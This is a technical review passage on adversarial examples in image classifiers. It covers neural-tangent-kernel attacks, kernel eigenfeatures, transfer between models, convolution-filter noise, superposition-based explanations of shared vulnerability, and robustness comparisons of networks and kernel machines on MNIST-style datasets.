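The exponential term is the part of the labels that the network has not yet fitted. It shrinks to zero, leaving f(x) = k(x) K⁻¹ Y, an ordinary kernel machine with coefficients α = K⁻¹Y. An individual network differs from this average because its random starting weights give it some output before training. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore subtracted each network's initial output before comparing the network with the kernel.

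### The one-step attack

To attack the kernel predictor, Tsilivis and Kempe turned its score into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the label is +1, and used the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

(p − ŷ) ∇ₓ f(x)

where ŷ is 1 if the true label is +1 and 0 if it is −1. Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative for the first label and positive for the second, so its sign is always −y. FGSM uses only signs, and the attack becomes

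x′ = x − y · ε · sign(∇ₓ f(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ f(x) is a weighted sum of the kernel's gradients, Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓ K(x, xᵢ), so it has an exact formula when the kernel does. With ten classes, the attack lowers the score of the correct class while raising the average of all the scores, weighted by the class probabilities. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived versions of the attack for other loss functions and saw little difference in practice.

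The attacker needs the training images, their labels and the kernel of the target's architecture. The true label of the attacked image only sets the direction of the step, and the kernel's prediction can replace that label. The attacker does not need the target's weights, its answers to queries or a substitute network.

The attack that Tsilivis and Kempe call "training-free" requires no trained network, but it does require training a kernel machine by fitting the coefficients K⁻¹Y to the labels. This takes a kernel value for every pair of training images, or 100 million values for 10,000 images.

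### A Gaussian kernel by hand

The same steps work for any smooth kernel. Take two training points, (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1, and the Gaussian kernel K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2). The squared distance between the points is 2, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. To reproduce both labels, the coefficients must satisfy

α₁ + 0.37α₂ = 1 and 0.37α₁ + α₂ = −1

which gives α₁ ≈ 1.58 and α₂ ≈ −1.58. A test point at (0.6, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.852 to the first training point and 0.698 to the second. Its score is 1.58 × (0.852 − 0.698), or about 0.24, so the classifier assigns it the label +1.

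The gradient of the score at this point is about (1.20, −1.20), and its signs are (+, −). An attack with ε = 0.15 therefore subtracts 0.15 from the first coordinate and adds 0.15 to the second, moving the point to (0.45, 0.55). Its similarities are now 0.739 and 0.817, and the score falls to about −0.12, which changes the label.

This perturbation also transfers. Under the NTK of the two-layer networks, the original point scores 0.21 and the perturbed point scores −0.11. An infinitely wide network trained on these two points would therefore, on average, make the same mistake, although the perturbation came from a Gaussian kernel that was not derived from a network.

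Transfer is easy here because the two training points are symmetrical, and both kernels put the boundary halfway between them. Another classifier could label both training points correctly but put the boundary elsewhere. For example, the perturbation would not fool a classifier that labels a point +1 whenever its first coordinate exceeds 0.3. Even here, the training points suggest a direction for the perturbation but do not determine how large it must be.

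### Wide networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on all ten digits of MNIST and on classifying cars and airplanes from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. Training changed only the first layer's weights, while the second layer kept its random values of +1 or −1. They trained each network for 100,000 passes through the data with a small fixed step size, using three random starts per dataset.

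At intervals during training, Tsilivis and Kempe measured the cosine similarity between the pixel gradients of the network's loss and of the kernel's loss. They then attacked the network with its own gradients and with the kernel's, using ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The networks' gradients were closely aligned with the kernel's throughout training on both datasets, though the paper only plots the cosine similarities as curves. Kernel perturbations lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as white-box perturbations did, and on the car and airplane task both eventually reduced it to 0%. The MNIST results were similar, and networks with different random initializations had almost the same gradients, all close to the kernel's.

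The experiment had no random-noise baseline, but noise is unlikely to explain the result. Guessing would get about half of the cars and airplanes right, so an accuracy of 0% means the perturbations pushed images into the other class rather than just obscuring them. On MNIST, a change of 0.3 in every pixel has an l2 length of 8.4. In the 2013 experiments, noise of that length made two small networks misclassify only about 5% of images.

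For these wide networks, the result rules out individual weights as the main source of the vulnerability, because the kernel contains no particular network's weights yet gave nearly the same perturbations as the networks did. That leaves a combination of data, architecture and training method. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because each kernel attack used the target's own training images and the kernel of the target's own architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe also matched the length of training, aligning the kernel's time scale with the network's by hand at 1,000 passes and then assuming that the two advanced in proportion.

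The kernel machine is also vulnerable. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tested the kernel of a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST. It classified 98.46% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 0.07% after a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.3. A model can therefore be highly vulnerable without learning features in hidden layers. Vulnerability depends on the kernel, however, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* found well-tuned kernel machines generally more robust than standard networks on simple images.

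### Features from the kernel's eigenvectors

Ilyas and colleagues allowed any function of an image to count as a feature, which let Nakkiran construct artificial non-robust features for any dataset. A kernel and a training set together give a fixed list of features instead. The kernel matrix has as many eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … as there are training images, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. The trained predictor is the sum of one part for each eigenvector:

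fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) (k(x) · vᵢ) (vᵢ · Y)

The images and the kernel determine the eigenvectors, and the labels determine how much each one contributes. In the example with two points, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 1.37 and 0.63. The labels +1 and −1 have no component along (1, 1), so the second eigenvector accounts for the whole prediction.

Each part, or feature, gives any image its own score, so it can be tested as a classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe called a feature useful if its accuracy beat guessing, and robust if it kept some of that accuracy under an FGSM attack. Many of the first 100 features of the kernels they examined were useful but not robust. The plotted gradients of these features looked random to people.

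The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. This fits the earlier calculation for linear features, in which a feature is fragile when the images vary little along its direction. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues later proved a version of the observation for NTK features in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023). A wide network also learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first, since part i of its prediction grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt). This would explain why networks become more accurate but less robust as standard training continues.

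Tsilivis and Kempe compared architectures using seven kernels, five for fully connected networks of different depths and two for convolutional networks. They plotted the gradient of each kernel's first five features for a picture of a car, and the plots looked much the same across all seven. The fourth feature seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The overall mix of useful and robust features also changed little between architectures on the same dataset.

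This supports a shared origin in the data, but the comparison is by eye, with no similarity score. The plots show the top features, which tend to be robust, while an attack relies mainly on fragile, lower-ranked ones. Two kernels could have similar colour and edge features but quite different fragile ones.

Some of the agreement may also come from similarities between the kernels. Tsilivis and Kempe point out that the kernel of a deeper fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel of a shallower one, and suggest this might explain transfer between depths. If inputs were spread evenly over a sphere, all kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs would have the same eigenfunctions, regardless of the labels. Real images are not spread this way, but the five fully connected kernels are still too closely related to count as five independent tests.

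Keeping only the robust features did not produce a robust classifier in general. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under attack and rebuilt the predictor from the best ones. This gained some robustness on the car and airplane task, with the best result at an intermediate number of features. On ten-class MNIST, they couldn't reach useful accuracy without losing the robustness. The classifier's vulnerability evidently does not come only from a set of non-robust features that could be removed.

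### Changing the training data with a kernel

The kernel machine's prediction is a closed-form function of its training set, so a computer can also calculate how each training pixel affects the error on attacked images. Tsilivis and colleagues used this to optimize the training data for robustness while keeping the kernel fixed. Their algorithm attacks a batch of images with PGD, adjusts the training images and labels to reduce the resulting error, and repeats. The table gives accuracy on the original MNIST test images, with ε = 0.3.

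| Kernel | Training images | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers | Original | 98.46% | 0.07% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 40,000 optimised | 97.67% | 42.94% |
| Convolutional, three layers | 5,000 optimised | 96.31% | 76.62% |

Kernel machines and networks trained on the optimised images both withstood gradient attacks, but attacks that did not rely on the usual gradients defeated them. Training on the new images had made the gradients with respect to the pixels almost vanish, so PGD had little to follow even though adversarial examples still existed. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the vulnerability depends on the data than it first appears, although only the training set changed within each kernel.

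Tsilivis and colleagues then found the same problem in networks trained on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images of Ilyas and colleagues. These networks failed against stronger attacks once the perturbations were large enough, so tests with gradient attacks had overestimated how much rebuilding the data improved robustness. Data can clearly change how a model responds to PGD, but that is weaker evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data than a real gain in robustness would have been.

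### Networks that learn their own features

The networks in the kernel experiments have 10,000 hidden units, so with CIFAR-10 images the trained layer has about 31 million weights, close to WRN-28-10's total. But these weights are all in one layer, and each changes so little during training that the network hardly changes which patterns it responds to. LeNet and WideResNet instead learn their filters during training, and those filters might create weaknesses that a fixed kernel can't predict.

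To measure how much the kernel changes in more ordinary networks, Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST, recalculating the kernel from the current weights during training. In both networks, the kernel rotated substantially early in training and then more slowly. A kernel calculated before training would therefore describe the final network poorly.

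Earlier work found that networks often behave almost linearly in their weights after the first few passes through the training data. An attacker might do better with a kernel calculated at that point, but would need a partly trained network, and the perturbations would again depend on what that network had learned.

No published study appears to have tested kernel perturbations on LeNet, WideResNet or any other ordinarily trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe called for a study across more architectures, kernels and datasets. The November 2026 comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* comes closest, but it attacks each model directly. Its "black-box" attack isn't a transfer test either, because it estimates the target's gradient by querying the target with small random changes to the input.

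That study suggests that kernel machines would make workable sources of adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 8/255, PGD reduced a Gaussian support vector machine's accuracy to 50.67%, compared with 77.25% for the query attack. The machine's gradients evidently contain useful information about where its decision boundary lies.

A convincing test would compare perturbations from several kernels with those from an independently trained copy of the target and with noise of the same length. If LeNet were the target and a Gaussian kernel's perturbations fooled it nearly as often as a second LeNet's did, the architecture could explain little of the transfer. The architecture would matter much more if only perturbations from LeNet's own tangent kernel worked.

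The November 2026 study also includes *recursive feature machines*, which could test the effect of learned features. These kernel machines repeatedly adjust how much each direction in pixel space counts towards similarity, based on which directions their predictions are most sensitive to. They learn which patterns matter without any layers, so comparing them with a fixed kernel would show whether learned features improve transfer to networks.

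### Linear support vector machines and networks

In an older MNIST experiment, Charles and colleagues tested transfer between ordinary networks and a simple kind of kernel machine. They trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 moderately sized networks, each on 10,000 randomly chosen training images. A linear support vector machine is a kernel machine whose similarity function is the inner product x · xᵢ, so it can learn only a linear score for each digit.

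For each classifier, they made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images using a 40-step gradient attack, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.40 per pixel. This gave 50,000 examples from each type of model at each budget, and they added 50,000 randomly perturbed images for comparison. They tested every classifier on all of these images. When a classifier was tested on examples from its own type, one in 50 had been made on that classifier, so white-box attacks could account for at most 2 percentage points of its error rate.

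Adversarial examples often transferred from one support vector machine to another and from one network to another, even though the models had learned from different random subsets of the data. The networks' examples also fooled the support vector machines much more often than noise did, though less often than examples from other support vector machines. Examples made on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. Charles and colleagues had expected this asymmetry from their theorems on linear classifiers and simple two-layer networks.

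Drawing digits from the same source was therefore not enough for strong transfer in both directions. The result also shows that the NTK attack's success does not extend to all kernels. A tangent kernel matched to its network reproduced the white-box attack almost exactly, while a linear kernel did barely better than noise. But the targets also differed, so part of the contrast could come from the unusually wide and slowly trained networks in the NTK experiment.

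Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial examples transferred best from an MNIST network without hidden layers. Their targets were fully connected networks, and their attack took a single step. Charles and colleagues used 40 steps, which may have fitted the perturbations too closely to the source network.

The type of linear model may also matter. The support vector machines used a one-vs-rest design, which Tramèr and colleagues suspected of changing the directions an attacker finds. Neither experiment varied these choices one at a time, so the results don't show that linear models in general transfer badly.

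### Noise from small convolution filters

In image processing, "kernel" also means a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that slides across an image. This meaning is unrelated to kernel machines or the NTK. At each pixel, a 3 × 3 filter multiplies the pixel and its eight neighbours by the corresponding weights and adds the results. Depending on the weights, the output may be a blurred copy of the image or a map of its edges.

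In *Almost for Free* (May 2026), Warnecke and Rieck used such filters to make adversarial noise. They adjusted the filter's weights to raise a trained network's loss as much as possible, then added the filter's output to each image. Unlike a universal perturbation, this noise varies from image to image, although the filter stays the same. They optimised one set of filters on each of three ImageNet networks and tried each set on the other two networks, using 5,000 test images.

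The next table shows how well the 3 × 3 filters transferred. Each figure is a filter's success in changing the target's answer, as a percentage of the success of the filter optimised on that target, so it is not an ordinary transfer rate. The stronger noise has a root mean square of 25.5 brightness levels out of 255, and the weaker noise about 8.

| Filter optimised on | Noise | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
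|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Stronger | 100% | 102% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | Stronger | 93% | 100% | 82% |
| Inception-v3 | Stronger | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| VGG-13 | Weaker | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet-50 | Weaker | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception-v3 | Weaker | 91% | 75% | 100% |

The VGG-13 filter worked about as well on the other networks as their own filters did. Warnecke and Rieck attribute the high transfer to the filter's small number of weights, which are too few to capture much detail about one network. That can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-50 filter is equally small but lost half of its relative success on the other networks when the noise was weaker.

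Much of the effect may come from adding a texture that all three networks recognise. When a 5 × 5 filter optimised on ResNet-50 changed that network's prediction at the weaker setting, the new prediction was "window screen" 39.1% of the time. The perturbed images are covered in a fine, regular pattern that looks a little like a window screen.

Warnecke and Rieck needed a trained network to choose the weights for these filters, but they also tested a version that needs no network. It uses the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector from 1973, and subtracts the detected edges from the image. For the same overall amount of change, this attack fooled VGG-13 less often than random noise did, ResNet-50 about equally often, and Inception-v3 slightly more often. The attack does not use labels or training images, so it cannot target the patterns that separate classes.

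## How correlations in the data can produce shared weaknesses

The kernel attacks couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, but in an artificial task researchers can change only the data. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. How often attacks transferred between these networks depended on which inputs tended to occur together in the training data.

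### Four classes in two dimensions

This explanation relies on superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and many features seem to correspond to directions in that space. A plane has only two directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than two features in a plane, some of their directions must overlap, so a change in one feature affects the network's measurement of others. This effect, called interference, does little harm when most features are absent from most inputs, because absent features can't interfere.

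Suppose a network must identify the largest of several quantities x₁, x₂, …. It assigns each quantity a unit vector vᵢ in a plane and adds these vectors, weighted by the quantities, to get a point h = Σ xᵢvᵢ. The score for class j is the inner product vⱼ · h.

With three classes, the directions can be 120 degrees apart. Any two of them then have an inner product of −½, so the first class scores x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. This equals 1.5x₁ minus half the total of all three quantities. The same amount is subtracted from every class's score, so the class with the largest quantity still scores highest despite the interference.

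With four classes, it can. Put the directions 90 degrees apart in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, so that 1 is opposite 3 and 2 is opposite 4. The scores are

z₁ = x₁ − x₃, z₂ = x₂ − x₄, z₃ = x₃ − x₁, z₄ = x₄ − x₂

The input (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.8 for class 1 and 0.6 for class 2, so the network correctly picks class 1. An attacker who can change each quantity by 0.06 lowers x₁ and x₄ and raises x₂ and x₃, giving (0.84, 0.76, 0.16, 0.04). The first quantity is still the largest, but class 1 now scores 0.68 and class 2 scores 0.72. Half of the change in the gap between the scores came from x₃ and x₄, which don't affect whether x₁ is larger than x₂.

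In a second network, classes 3 and 4 swap places, so the first two scores are x₁ − x₄ and x₂ − x₃. The perturbation leaves these scores unchanged at 0.80 and 0.60, so it doesn't transfer. The two networks have the same amount of interference, but between different classes.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already linked superposition to adversarial examples. In its small networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Correlations between features also influenced how the networks arranged them. Features that often occur together tend to be at right angles, while those that rarely occur together are more likely to overlap.

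### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues used a larger version of this example as their task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into groups of equal size, one per class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

Here a computer can find the correct answer after any perturbation by adding up the groups again, whereas with photographs someone has to judge whether a perturbed cat still looks like a cat. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

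The main network is linear. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input x to m numbers, h = W_e x, where m is smaller than the number of classes. A decoder matrix W_d turns h into class scores, z = W_d h. Each column of W_e is the direction for one input number, and after training the directions within a class line up. Stevinson and colleagues also checked their findings on a non-linear version.

This compression can work better when more of the inputs are zero. With seven classes in two dimensions, the network was 98% accurate when 2% of the inputs were non-zero, but 34% accurate when all of them were. With three classes, it was 100% accurate in both cases, as expected from the 120-degree arrangement.

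### Deriving the best perturbation

Write wⱼ for the row of W_d that gives the score of class j. To push an input from class j to class k, an attacker wants to raise the difference between the two scores, (wₖ − wⱼ) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it raises the difference by

(wₖ − wⱼ) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

For a perturbation of fixed l2 length, this inner product is largest when both vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

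δ ∝ W_eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

In the trained networks, the decoder was the transpose of the encoder, so wⱼ is the direction vⱼ of class j. The change to input i is then proportional to vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ), which measures how differently that input interferes with classes k and j. For an attack from class 1 to class 2 in the four-class example, the formula gives (−1, +1, +1, −1), the pattern used above.

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula predicted. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random perturbations. This is a weaker test than it may seem, because PGD could hardly have found anything very different: the gradient it follows in a linear network is always a combination of terms like the one in the formula.

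The formula also explains why attacks fail when m equals the number of classes. The network can then put all the class directions at right angles, and if they have equal lengths, each class's score is proportional to its group's sum. To change the network's answer, an attacker has to change which group has the largest sum, which also changes the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. Training only approximates right angles, so a more thorough search might still find a few adversarial examples where two groups' sums are nearly tied.

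Another test kept one class at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the attack. If a rotation Q turns each direction vᵢ into Qvᵢ, the inner product Qvᵢ · (Qvₖ − Qvⱼ) equals vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ), because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The best perturbation depends on the directions only through these products. Two networks can therefore have quite different weights but share every attack direction. This is expected, because such networks also give identical scores to every input.

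### Changing only the correlations

In the central experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept the network and training method fixed and varied only how the input features occurred together. In the uncorrelated condition, each feature was active (non-zero) independently of the rest. In the paired condition, each feature of one class was active together with a partner in another class. In the global condition, the classes formed a ring, each input had a random position on it, and classes near that position were more likely to be active.

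The experiment compared 25 pairs of networks per condition, trained from different random starts with seven classes in two dimensions. The similarity between two networks' feature arrangements was the correlation between their sets of cosines, taken over all pairs of feature directions in each network. Rotating an arrangement does not change this measure.

The ICML 2026 version of the paper gives somewhat different transfer rates from an earlier version, so the table includes both. The similarity scores are from the earlier version.

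| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer, earlier version | Transfer, ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| Global | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to networks avoiding interference between classes that are often active together. In the four-class example, a network loses little by placing classes 1 and 3 opposite each other if they never occur together. If the data favours no such pairing, many arrangements work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. With global correlations, essentially one arrangement remains, apart from rotation. The transfer result doesn't depend on this mechanism being right. It requires only that the same correlations lead different networks to the same arrangement.

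A separate comparison helps to rule out the possibility that correlated data might increase transfer simply by making networks more fragile, without making their attack directions more alike. It kept the bottleneck at two dimensions and varied the number of classes, with an attack budget of 0.1. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under a white-box attack.

| Classes | Uncorrelated: accuracy | Uncorrelated: transfer | Fully correlated: accuracy | Fully correlated: transfer |
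|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 9.8% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 9.9% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 23.5% | 34.8% | 98.6% |

With six or eight classes, the correlated networks were indeed more fragile. With four classes, the two kinds were almost equally robust, yet transfer was ten times as high with correlated data. (With two classes, no attack succeeded, so there was nothing to transfer.)

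Here the weakness comes from compression, and the data determines which classes interfere. The data plays a different causal role in the account based on non-robust features. When the attacker in the four-class example raises x₃ to make the network choose class 2, x₃ needn't predict class 2 anywhere in the data. The attack works only because the network has stored class 3 opposite class 1. Widening the bottleneck would remove the vulnerability. Without the correlations, each network would still be vulnerable, but mostly to perturbations made for it.

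### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues also studied a network that is vulnerable although its features don't overlap. It adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, all stored in directions at right angles to one another. The output depends on precise values of these waves, and small perturbations can corrupt them.

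Knowing the frequencies was enough to build an attack by hand. For the sum 0 + 0, a perturbation made of waves at those frequencies succeeded at a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD. But none of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies.

These networks had the same data, architecture and training method, yet shared no weakness when their frequencies differed. Because 113 is prime, all 56 possible frequencies suit the task equally well, so the random initialization determines which ones a network uses. The data for the uncorrelated networks similarly allowed more than one solution.

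### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on images with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The team trained six-layer transformers on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and froze the weights. They then replaced each network's final layer with a linear bottleneck of two, three, five or ten dimensions, followed by scores for the ten classes.

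The table gives results for PGD with a budget of 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. The third column is accuracy under attack as a percentage of accuracy without one. The last column is the average transfer rate between networks with the same bottleneck width but different random starts.

| Bottleneck width | Accuracy, no attack | Share kept under attack | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
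| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 42.1% |

Narrower bottlenecks made the networks more fragile and usually increased transfer. The trend was clearer under an l2 budget of 0.5, where transfer rose from 31.6% at width 10 to 50.2% at width 2. The class directions were also ordered and grouped consistently across random starts, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together.

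However, much of the transfer occurred without forced compression. At width 10, where each class can have its own dimension, 42.1% of attacks still transferred. The networks were also still vulnerable, keeping only 10.5% of their normal accuracy under an attack budget of 0.05. Superposition in earlier layers might be responsible, but this experiment can't show that because it changed only the last layer.

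The increase in transfer at narrow widths may not come entirely from shared geometry. At width 2, the networks misclassified 46% of unmodified images. Stevinson and colleagues define transfer as the success rate of one model's attacks on another. If this rate includes images the target already misclassified, ordinary errors would raise it. More fragile targets are also easier to fool with any perturbation.

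The shared arrangement disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a large transformer pretrained on about 14 million other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and the class directions in the bottleneck were evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between starts. They concluded that the arrangement depends on correlations in the network's representations, which reflect the classes it tends to confuse. A network that confuses almost no classes has no such pattern. So whether networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images share an arrangement depends on what they learned beforehand. A useful test would be whether attacks transfer less often between these pretrained networks' bottlenecks, as they should if shared geometry explains transfer.

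### Why this doesn't settle transfer between architectures

Stevinson and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced the transformer with a ResNet-18, and the 2026 version adds a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. But they repeated the experiment separately for each architecture and did not test perturbations from one architecture on another.

The theory predicts that attacks transfer between two networks when the inner products between features are the same in both. The networks in these tests had bottlenecks of equal width. If the widths differed, the inner products would match only partly, even in otherwise identical networks, because ten directions that fill five dimensions can't have the same inner products as ten directions in a plane. The theory therefore doesn't say that attacks should transfer between networks of different widths.

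Ordinary networks also don't have such a narrow bottleneck at the end. WRN-28-10 has 640 channels in its last stage, more than enough for ten class directions at right angles. If superposition makes it vulnerable, the interference must be between finer features, such as textures or parts of objects, and nobody has a complete list of those. A Gaussian kernel machine has no narrow layer but is still vulnerable. Correlations in images could lead a LeNet and a WideResNet to represent the same features in overlapping directions, but these experiments don't test that.

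### Superposition as a general cause

Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability and that vulnerability can also exist without it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples in real networks. They argue that it could explain why attacks look like noise, why they transfer and why networks learn from relabelled adversarial images.

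The experiments altered superposition directly only in toy networks, which are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer leads these networks to store more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features mattered as well as the amount of superposition.

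Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks adversarially. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In the one pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

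Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks comes from ordinary ResNet-18s without an added bottleneck. They could not change superposition in these networks, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition.

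PGD attacks raised the number of autoencoder features active per image in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM barely changed it. An attack that exploits interference between many features might have this effect, but a perturbation could also activate many features without relying on their overlap.

The comparison between robust and standard networks also fits another explanation. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Robustness and superposition would then change together even if interference did not cause the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they can't measure how much superposition adds to the vulnerability of real networks.

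Later in 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry the same information without interference. Adversarial training raised this number up to twofold on two-class tasks, but could lower it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to show an increase. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones.

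These results contradict a general rule that robust networks have less superposition. They may be compatible with the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues found that reductions in superposition are more likely when the task is hard for the network's size, and ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10. Both estimates of superposition depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's features.

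Neither study measured transfer. The amount of superposition alone couldn't predict it, because swapping classes 3 and 4 in the four-class example stops the attack from transferring without changing the number of features per dimension. To explain transfer between a LeNet and a WideResNet, researchers would need to know whether the same features interfere in both.

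## Same data, different models and training methods

Stevinson and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the data. The reverse experiment is to train different models on the same images. If the data alone determined the vulnerability, models that classify those images about equally well should be about equally easy to fool, whatever their architecture or training method.

### LeNet and WideResNet on the same images

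*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compares LeNet-5, WRN-28-10, fully connected networks and several kinds of kernel machine, trained on Fashion-MNIST, QMNIST and KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters in the MNIST format). The researchers attacked each model with PGD, using that model's own gradients. The table gives the percentage of test images that the two convolutional networks still classified correctly.

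| Budget per pixel | Fashion-MNIST: LeNet | Fashion-MNIST: WRN | KMNIST: LeNet | KMNIST: WRN | QMNIST: LeNet | QMNIST: WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.54 | 93.57 | 95.49 | 98.61 | 98.91 | 99.46 |
| 1/255 | 84.04 | 77.60 | 94.92 | 98.45 | 98.75 | 99.37 |
| 4/255 | 55.67 | 13.54 | 92.40 | 97.60 | 98.00 | 99.03 |
| 8/255 | 26.88 | 0.02 | 87.34 | 94.99 | 96.42 | 98.31 |
| 12/255 | 8.95 | 0.00 | 80.23 | 84.18 | 93.43 | 96.72 |
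| 20/255 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 57.57 | 30.65 | 79.66 | 75.85 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.58 | 1.01 | 35.52 | 1.68 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the WideResNet was more accurate than LeNet without an attack but less accurate at an attack budget of 1/255. On the character and digit datasets, it stayed ahead up to 12/255 and fell behind at 20/255. The paper concludes that the WideResNet loses accuracy faster as the budget grows. That is true at large budgets, but for characters and digits, which network is more robust depends on the budget.

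Accuracy varied more between datasets than between networks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the WideResNet was 98 percentage points less accurate on clothing than on digits, while the largest gap between the two networks on any one dataset was 27 points.

These are white-box measurements, not transfer rates, so they don't show how often a perturbation computed on one network would fool the other.

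Some of the gap between LeNet and the WideResNet could also come from training length or chance rather than architecture. The researchers trained LeNet for 50 passes through the data and the WideResNet for 20, and they report only one result for each network.

### Kernel machines

The kernel machines differ in their similarity function and loss. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), uses the distance between two images, whereas the Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance. Ridge regression uses the squared loss and logistic regression the cross-entropy loss. The next table compares some of these machines and support vector machines (SVMs) with the networks on Fashion-MNIST.

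| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 93.57% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| LeNet-5 | 90.54% | 26.88% | 0.18% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.62% | 50.67% | 8.29% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.26% | 66.33% | 30.35% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.01% | 69.11% | 34.76% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.18% | 73.03% | 48.19% |

Laplacian ridge regression was 0.3 points less accurate than LeNet on unmodified images, but 39 points more accurate under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255. The kernel machines' reported advantage was up to 40 points on ten-class tasks and 70 points on two-class tasks. The two-class figure comes from distinguishing T-shirts from bags, where Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network at 20/255.

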